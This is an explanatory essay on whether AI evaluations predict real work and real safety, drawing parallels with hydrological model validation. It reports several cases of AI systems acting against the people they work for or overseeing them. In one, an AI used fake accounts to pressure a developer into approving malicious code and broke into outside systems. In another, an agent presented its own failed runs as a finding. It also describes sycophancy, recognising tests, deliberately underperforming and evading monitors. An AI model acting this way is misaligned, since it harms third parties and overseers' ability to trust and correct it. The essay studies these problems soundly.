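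METR has since tried a design that avoids both difficulties by giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single task, and because everyone used AI, it can't show how much either system helped compared with working without AI.

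The most informative observations may be inside the AI companies, where outsiders can't check them. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

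### Would anyone accept the code?

METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. The maintainers rejected about half of the changes, for reasons including poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

If a system's code passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers reject half of the passing code, they would accept its work on only 35% of tasks. The effect on a time horizon would be larger. If every success rate in the table of ten tasks at each length were halved, the system would succeed less than half the time even on the shortest tasks, so no task would be short enough to give it a 50% horizon.

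These rejections may make the system look worse than it is in practice. Maintainers reject people's code too, and an engineer normally gets a chance to fix it. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only a few minutes' work. Still, the tests measured only whether the code ran correctly, while the maintainers also cared whether they could maintain it for years. METR has found more generally that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

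### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, tested AI systems on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The systems had to find background information and use tools as an employee would. The two best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the list that Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

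All of their work would still have needed revision. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but put far too much in its chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the systems are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier items. Another reason is that an employer may need every item met. Suppose a task has 20 independent items and a system has the same probability of meeting each one. At 65% per item, it meets all 20 about once in 5,000 attempts. At 95% per item, it meets them all in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. A system can therefore improve for years while producing almost nothing that an employer would accept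 unrevised, and then become usable quite quickly. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

A month later, Epoch AI tested six systems, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. The index may well have ranked the systems correctly, but an employer could not use it to determine whether the best of them was good enough.

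### Tests built from paid work

Other groups have tested AI systems on jobs that people are paid to do. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article quoted results from the time of GPT-5, when the best AI agent could automate 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 automated 1.7%, although it scored 57 to 58% on a broad test of cognitive abilities. About 46% of the failures were finished work below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or unusable files. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these figures describe systems that newer ones have since overtaken several times.

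OpenAI's GDPval covers many occupations, chosen partly by their share of the economy, as in some similar tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake because companies will use the most expensive AI systems only where they are worth the money. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate.

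Each choice suits a different question. A labour ministry wants to know about the whole economy, while an investor may care only about the fields that will pay for the best system. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. A software company that bought it for its overall ranking could have chosen poorly.

### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

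OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared these figures, and similar ones from Google, with the METR chart. METR had no horizon for the newest systems, so he used estimates that others had derived from Epoch AI's index. He found that the estimated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google for the same AI models.

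The estimate for the best system available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

The gap is evidence that test horizons don't carry over to work, but its size depends heavily on the 80% threshold. One objection Naam lists to his own argument is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The system in the table has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 15% of the requests at work were impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file was missing, the 50% horizon would fall to 43 minutes and the 80% horizon to just over four minutes, even though the system was equally capable.

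OpenAI's other figures also suggest a smaller gap at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. An agent that succeeds on nearly half of such tasks may have a 50% horizon of an hour or more, even if it reaches 80% only on 12-minute tasks.

Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, whose systems might do better, and wants the company to publish as much as OpenAI does.

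### Which kinds of work do the scores predict?

In mathematics, a high score has gone together with real results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the system scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. If anything, the score understated what the system could do, because benchmark designers need an answer key, and so even a perfect score shows only that a system can solve problems whose answers someone knows. Critics of benchmarks had expected a large step from there to unsolved problems, though *The “Length” of “Horizons”* made an exception for some famous questions in mathematics and science, where people know in advance what a solution has to look like. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof however it was found.

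Coding scores have correctly predicted the direction of progress but overestimated the quality of the finished product. As scores rose, AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but maintainers would not accept half the code that passed. Performance also varies greatly by type of task, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs (monitoring whether a model's training is going as planned) but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single coding score or time horizon would hide that difference.

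Capability scores have been least useful for predicting performance on work that depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Much the same systems could finish a week's worth of programming, so a long time horizon has so far predicted very little about this kind of work.

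## Can a safety evaluation show that an AI system is safe?

If an AI system can't do a job, users usually find out when they try it. But a false claim that a system is safe can go unnoticed for years, because it is about things the system hasn't yet done. Earth scientists had to support similar claims when governments planned to bury nuclear waste.

### Yucca Mountain and the duty to test

The US Department of Energy proposed to store highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. As with the salt beds in New Mexico, the department needed models to predict what would happen over thousands of years. In 1991 P. A. Davis and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories described how to validate such models. The usual method was to compare a model with field tests, laboratory tests and natural analogues, which are places where similar processes have already occurred naturally.

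Davis's team defined the first step of validation as developing "a strategy for demonstrating [regulatory] compliance". Oreskes and colleagues objected to this definition, which takes a positive result for granted. Davis's team also thought it wasteful to test a model under conditions that didn't matter for compliance, because a failure there might lead people to reject a model that was good enough for its purpose. Oreskes and colleagues replied that such failures show where a model stops working and may cast doubt on the ideas behind it.

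Davis's team wrote that models can never be validated, and that validation is therefore a process of building confidence. Oreskes and her colleagues called this almost incomprehensible, but it makes sense if a test can lower confidence as well as raise it. That requires someone to decide before the test which results would count against the model. A team that starts out planning to demonstrate compliance has little reason to make that decision.

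The law already required some testing. In 1986, a US federal appeals court ruled against the government in *Ohio v. EPA*, a case about the computer models used to set emission limits for power plants. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the court faulted the government for making no effort to find out how reliable its model was. They then asked what a government may claim once it has tested its model.

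### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system 3,000 chances to do something harmful and it never does. If the system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't show that. If people use the system 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million failure-free trials.

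Whether 3,000 trials are enough therefore depends on how serious the harm is. A company might tolerate 10,000 rude replies a day, but nobody should accept that many usable sets of instructions for making a weapon.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The comparison supports a more general rule, that evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to undo. Navaie doesn't propose the aviation figure as a target for AI, which lacks aviation's long record of well-understood failures.

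### When use differs from the tests

The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an unusual kind of user whom the evaluator never thought of, and the system fails in half of those uses. At 10 million uses a day, the system would fail these users 5,000 times a day, and no number of trials with ordinary users would reveal those failures.

Short tests can also miss risks that build up over long tasks. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. If every test has ten steps, the system has about a 74% chance of getting through all 3,000 tests without a failure. But a customer who gives it a single job with 2,000 steps faces about a 2% chance of harm.

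New tools can also make old tests irrelevant. An AI system that can only write text can't delete a company's files, so its clean record is little evidence of how it will treat those files once it has access to them. The river models in Australia had a similar weakness when hydrologists calibrated them with data from wet decades and used them in dry ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company later explained that its test results before release had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

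OpenAI had in effect assumed that its model didn't flatter users, just as early modellers of the ozone layer assumed that no reactions took place on ice particles. The small trial also shows that testing with real users isn't always enough, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI has since built tests from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The new AI model writes the next reply in an old conversation, and evaluators check that reply for problems. This makes the tests much more like real use. But the people in those conversations were talking to an older system, and they may ask a more capable one for new things.

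### Systems that can tell they are being tested

An AI system can sometimes tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, so it may behave differently in a test than it does otherwise. Hydrologists do not face this problem, because an aquifer behaves the same way whether or not they are measuring it.

In 2025 Joe Needham and his colleagues had AI models judge which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each type, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic described its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a document called a system card. It reported that in one set of automated tests, the system wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts.

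These figures measure different things. Needham's team asked the AI models directly, and a system that can answer correctly when asked may not consider the question during a task. The 13% includes only suspicions that the system wrote down. A system may also write that it is probably in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

If a system behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, the statistical bound is weaker. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. A dangerous system that recognised every test would pass as often as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, as it was for the two aquifers with the same water table.

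Evaluators disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters in practice. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its system Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the system's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about why some newer AI models behaved better in tests. The models may have been trained better or may be better at recognising tests, and a good test result alone is consistent with both explanations.

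### Tests that reached real people

The comparison with newer AI models followed an incident in AISI's testing. In a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the system took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

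An evaluator shouldn't expect the test's 21% failure rate (9 out of 43) in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. To estimate the failure rate in use from a failed test, the evaluator must assume that the test resembles ordinary use, just as they would if the system had passed. The failures do rule out the claim that the system would never do such a thing.

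Anthropic found four other incidents in tests by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. A system that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, so false beliefs about a test can make a system look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

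Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to both the set-up and the AI systems. It describes a failure of operational security, along with motivated reasoning by the systems and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had earlier been less clear. Its critic Nathan Calvin complained that it had blamed the set-up rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, then backed away from that claim. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

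The incidents also show how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

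### Anthropic's safety case

Since no test can cover every use, some developers combine several types of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, an engineer might argue that a bridge is safe because its steel can carry 60 tonnes, inspectors have found no cracks, and a weighbridge turns away any lorry over 40 tonnes. A critic can check each premise separately and, if the weighbridge is broken, see which part of the argument has failed.

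Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this type about misalignment, which roughly means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers would reject. The report covers the company's systems as of 15 July, including one more capable than Mythos 5 that only its staff could use. The misalignment section is about whether these systems might deliberately contribute to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying themselves out of the company's control. The section doesn't cover honest mistakes or sloppy code.

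Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims. Roughly, it argues that its systems are bad at hiding what they do, that hidden and severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably catch and stop most of what remained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews each claim, notes that these claims alone would make the risk "very low". Anthropic gave it the higher rating of "low", out of caution about what it didn't know. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had rated the risk from the company's earlier systems "very low, but not fully negligible".

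The company also listed ways its argument could be wrong. Its systems might be better at hiding things than it believes, and evaluation awareness might be more common. It argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests, because it also has experience with earlier systems and evidence about how it trained the current ones. Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness could undermine the tests much more, especially if a system is dangerous. But he welcomed the report, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

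### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the systems' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

The reviewers thought much less of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more damaging because, if Anthropic would probably have reached the same rating for a more dangerous system, the rating is weak evidence that this system is safe. Similarly, a good fit obtained by tuning is weak evidence for a numerical model. After seeing examples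 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

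METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

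It agreed because of later evidence. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The absence of such reports is something like a post-audit, because it comes from the months after release and doesn't depend on the original survey.

In both reviews, METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but lacked adequate evidence. As with the groundwater model in Nebraska, a conclusion that is right for the wrong reasons may be wrong next time, and an AI company takes that risk when it reuses a weak argument for its next, stronger system.

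Outside checks seem to be rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or outside attempts to make the system misbehave. Nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers is a very small sample, and only one person classified them.

### Which premises are grounded?

A safety case can be consistent and still rest on premises that nobody has checked outside a test. The table covers six of Anthropic's eight claims.

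| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Evidence from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| The systems probably lack strong covert abilities | They do badly when tests require them to hide their reasoning or actions | Little, and a system with such abilities might also hide them from the testers |
| The misalignment it knows about does little expected harm | The misbehaviour so far has not looked like part of a larger plan | Some, from real use and from the incidents |
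| Severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier systems, the training process and tests of behaviour | Some, because many people have used the earlier systems |
| Severe hidden misalignment in particular situations does little expected harm | Experience so far | Little, because the situations may not have come up yet |
| The company would probably stop most of the harm | A system would have to reason about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it | Mixed, since one incident went unnoticed from January to August |
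| The list of threats is good enough | Eight specific routes to a catastrophe | None that could settle it, because an unforeseen threat isn't on the list |

The last row, like the odds between rival numerical models, is limited to possibilities that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz suggests testing such a list by checking whether a company's safeguards also work against threats it didn't have in mind when it designed them. If they do, that is better evidence than success against the eight threats it had prepared for.

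The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic calculates risk by multiplying the chance of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. The company acknowledges that several of its claims would fail if its systems had strong covert abilities.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has strong covert abilities.

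| | No strong covert abilities (95% likely) | Strong covert abilities (5% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe hidden misalignment | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| Chance that safeguards miss it | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| Chance of both | 0.1% | 24% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the two averages, 2.45% and 13.5%, gives a 0.33% chance of both, about a quarter of the true figure. More than 90% of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the system can hide what it is doing. Further tests that only work on a system that can't do this would barely reduce the risk.

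The premise about monitoring may also weaken over time. Developers commonly have one AI system check another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that worked well on last year's systems may therefore miss more of what later systems do.

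Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove cleanly, and when a system does well on tests of its behaviour, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught it to game the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it. This would also help with a problem that Davis's team had at Yucca Mountain, because readers can't tell whether a process deserves their confidence if they see only its conclusion.

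METR itself accepted the low rating because it judged the systems' abilities to be limited, and abilities are easier to check than aims. People can watch an AI system fail at a long project, though a system could fail on purpose to seem weak. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The system sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

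But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. By November, METR had seen much more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rates the catastrophic risk from the July systems as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

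## Which earth-science tests can AI evaluators use, and where does the comparison fail?

AI evaluators can use most of the tests that exposed bad numerical models in earth science. They can try a system under changed conditions, publish a prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and later check it against what happened. Some of these practices require almost no resources, but AI companies have reasons to avoid a few of them.

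### A letting agency tests an assistant

Klemeš arranged his four tests for river models from easy to hard, and an evaluator could order tests of an AI office assistant the same way. In an invented example, Agency A manages rented homes and wants an assistant to answer tenants' emails. The developer adjusts the assistant's instructions using emails from last summer, when most tenants asked about keys and deposits. Evaluators then test the assistant on four new sets of 200 emails, and experienced staff judge the replies.

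| Emails | What has changed | Correct replies | Claim the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, summer | Only the emails | 85% | The assistant answers A's ordinary emails about this well |
| Agency B, summer | The firm, its leases and its software | 74% | It answers B's ordinary emails about this well |
| Agency A, January | The season, with burst pipes and broken boilers | 66% | A can expect about this in a hard winter month |
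| Agency B, January | The firm and the season | 51% | A new customer could get a result this low in a hard month |

If the developer advertises the assistant as "85% accurate", only Agency A in summer will get that accuracy. Each score's margin of error, five to seven points, accounts only for the choice of emails. Two hundred emails from Agency B are good evidence of how the assistant performs there, but weak evidence of how it would perform at a neighbouring agency. Andréassian and his colleagues had the same worry about rivers, and wanted hydrologists to test their models on sets of catchments as large and varied as possible.

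The developer still needs to run the hardest test, because adding up the losses from the easier ones may not predict its result. Here the score drops 11 points for a new firm and 19 for winter. Adding those losses suggests a score of 55%, close to the actual 51%, but nobody could have known beforehand that the estimate would be close. Agency B might have had an unusual emergency procedure that mattered only in January.

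AI developers routinely run the easiest of these tests by holding back some of their data. Harder tests are less common. In Navaie's small pilot study, four of the ten alignment papers reported how a method performed in the worst case or against an adversary.

At ten minutes each, judging the 800 replies would take one person about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of work. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, since Agency B would have to show its tenants' emails to outsiders. If B's standard letters were online, they may also have been in the training data, in which case B is not new to the assistant.

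### Forecasting the first winter

The ShoreShop competition's organisers removed all geographical information about their beach and shifted the coordinates so that no entrant could look up the answer. An AI developer can make a blind prediction more easily, by publishing it before releasing the system.

Suppose ten new agencies will start using the assistant in October. Two people at the developer, Ana and Ben, publish forecasts for the end of January. Ana has seen only the 85% score, and Ben has seen all four scores.

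| Event | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of January's replies are correct | 90% | 20% | No |
| At least one agency stops using the assistant | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| The assistant sends a tenant's details to the wrong person | 10% | 30% | No |
| Staff spend less time on email | 90% | 70% | Yes |

The Brier score, which meteorologists use for forecasts such as the chance of rain, is the average squared error:

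$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of events. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Ana scores (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4, or about 0.37, and Ben scores (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.12. Ana would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25 and requires no information about the events.

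The score also discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse 0.30 by saying 100%. Four questions are too few to prove that Ben is the better forecaster, but a developer who published twenty forecasts with every release would soon have a useful record.

We would learn little about catastrophes from that record. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a forecaster who gives that probability will score, on average, one millionth of a point better than one who says the disaster is impossible.

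Some published forecasts about AI come close to true blind predictions. Cotra's public prediction of METR's longest time horizon in 2026 was easy to check, but it concerned a test score. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study on the effects of automating AI research, a much broader subject than how one system will behave. OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, which could produce true blind predictions if the company published the expected rates of bad replies before release and the observed rates afterwards.

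Writing such forecasts takes a few hours, which may deter companies less than the prospect of a public list of their mistakes. A developer could also change the system after release to make a forecast come true, much as a town can add sand to a beach so that the shoreline matches a forecast. ShoreShop accepted new entries after revealing the answers but marked them with an asterisk on its leaderboard, and developers could mark updated systems similarly.

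### Going back to see what happened

To find out why January went badly, which a Brier score can't show, the developer needs a post-audit that separates how the assistant performed from how people used it, as Hausfather's team separated the climate's response from emissions.

Suppose Ana had expected 80% of the replies to be correct. She assumed that 75% of the emails would be routine, with 90% of the replies correct, and that the rest would be urgent, with 50% correct. In fact 65% of the emails were urgent, and only 64% of the replies were correct. The assistant did exactly as well on each type of email as Ana had expected, but she had underestimated how many emails would be urgent that winter. A better assistant would get more replies right, but Ana also needs a better forecast of when boilers break to predict the overall result accurately.

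Post-audits of AI systems can go out of date quickly. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, and they covered systems as they stood three to four months earlier. If a developer replaces its system every two months, an audit that takes four months will describe a version two generations old.

Auditors can get around part of this problem by judging the testing method rather than each version. If the same tests correctly predicted how six successive versions would behave in use, auditors have some reason to trust them for the seventh. That trust would be misplaced if the seventh version was the first that could recognise the tests.

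The work also takes a lot of staff time, even to answer one question about one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

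### Limits, purposes and plain words

Evaluators can adopt three other habits much more easily. The first is setting limits on acceptable errors. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* that regulators of geothermal projects use traffic-light rules, which specify in advance how much seismic activity should make operators slow down or stop.

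Agency A can work out its limit from the way it will use the assistant. If checking a draft takes two minutes and writing a reply from scratch takes six, the average time per email is

$$2 + 6\,(1 - p)$$

minutes, where $p$ is the share of drafts that are correct. The assistant saves time if $p$ is above one third. The agency might therefore require 40% for drafts that staff will check and 99% for replies that go straight to tenants. Even the 51% score meets the lower limit, because staff would spend about five minutes on each email instead of six. The 85% score doesn't come close to the higher one.

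AI companies already set some limits in advance, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. But METR and Anthropic couldn't easily settle whether the July systems had crossed it. A seismometer can measure a tremor, but no instrument measures how much AI speeds up research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving about 2 times as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If a company had promised to stop at double the old rate, people could have used that estimate to argue that it had to stop or that it didn't. The promise would work better if it also stated who measures the rate and what happens when the result is unclear.

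A written purpose makes it easier to choose a limit. Menke and colleagues propose an eight-point checklist for machine learning that informs decisions about geothermal energy and about storing carbon dioxide or hydrogen underground. Users have to name the decision, state the conditions in which the evidence supports the method, report stress tests and say who can override the method. The checklist also covers what to do when a method fails. For example, if its 90% ranges contain only 60% of the pressure readings left out of its training, engineers should correct the ranges before relying on them.

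An AI evaluator could put most of this on one page. For Agency A, the evaluator would write that the decision is whether staff must check every reply. This is harder for general-purpose AI systems, because people can ask them almost anything and, as Navaie points out, no finite set of tests can cover every input. The evaluator can still state each test's purpose, even if the system has thousands of uses.

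Neutral wording is easy to adopt. According to Andréassian, Oreskes and her colleagues held that one should call a numerical model better than an alternative, not simply good. He also cites a proposal by Biondi and colleagues that modellers should discuss a model's limitations in as much detail as its strengths. An AI developer could write "85% of replies to 200 summer emails at one agency were correct" instead of "handles tenant correspondence". The longer version is less attractive in an advertisement, which may be why companies avoid it.

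### The aquifer that evaluators can copy

Hydrologists can rerun a numerical model, but they can't copy the Dakota Aquifer or rerun its history. AI evaluators can copy the AI system itself and run it again.

They can therefore do experiments that are impossible on a real aquifer. Suppose Agency A suspects that the assistant gives worse replies to angry tenants. The agency's records can't show whether anger is the cause, because tenants also get angry about harder problems. An evaluator can write the same 200 emails in a calm tone and an angry one, keep the facts identical and compare the replies. If the assistant gets 70% of the calm emails right and 60% of the angry ones, the tone probably caused the difference.

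Evaluators can also look inside a system or study it at different stages of training. They may be able to read its chain of thought, the working text that many AI models write before they answer. Hydrologists have nothing comparable for an aquifer, though a chain of thought isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

Many results also arrive sooner in AI evaluation than in earth science. Menke and colleagues contrast underground hydrogen stores, where engineers can check forecasts after each weekly or seasonal cycle, with carbon dioxide stores, whose long-term safety nobody can check during a research project. An AI system that answers tenants' emails is like a hydrogen store, because the agency learns within days whether a plumber came. A claim that AI systems will never cause a catastrophe is more like a claim about the long-term safety of a carbon dioxide store,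 because no research project lasts long enough to confirm it.

### Why the comparison breaks down

Hydrologists in South Dakota knew something was wrong when wells took six times as much water as Darcy's law could account for. AI evaluators have no equivalent of Darcy's law or the conservation of mass. If an assistant scores 85% on one test and 51% on another, the evaluator can't use such a law to decide which score to doubt.

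Public AI tests also become less useful as developers adjust their systems to them. Suppose the winter emails from Agency B became a popular benchmark. Developers would tune their systems on similar emails, and the score might rise from 51% to 80% while results at other agencies hardly improved. Evaluators would then need emails from another agency and another winter, whereas a hydrologist can use the same well for decades because the aquifer doesn't adapt to the test.

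An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, so even a test with new emails may not show how it behaves with real tenants. Evaluators can make the system less likely to recognise the test by using real emails and the agency's own software, but this makes mistakes during the test more dangerous.

Users change too, and may check an assistant's replies less carefully as it improves. Suppose the assistant gets 85% of replies right and staff catch nine in ten of its errors, so 1.5 wrong replies per hundred reach tenants. A new version gets 95% right, but staff come to trust it and catch only half of its errors. Now 2.5 wrong replies per hundred reach tenants, even though the assistant has improved. Earth scientists have had similar trouble, as when Nebraska's farmers pumped far more than the modellers expected. But the farmers were not reacting to the numerical model's accuracy, as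 the staff are to the assistant's.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Some of these tests require access to systems and records that AI companies keep private. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

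In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have "employee-like" access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

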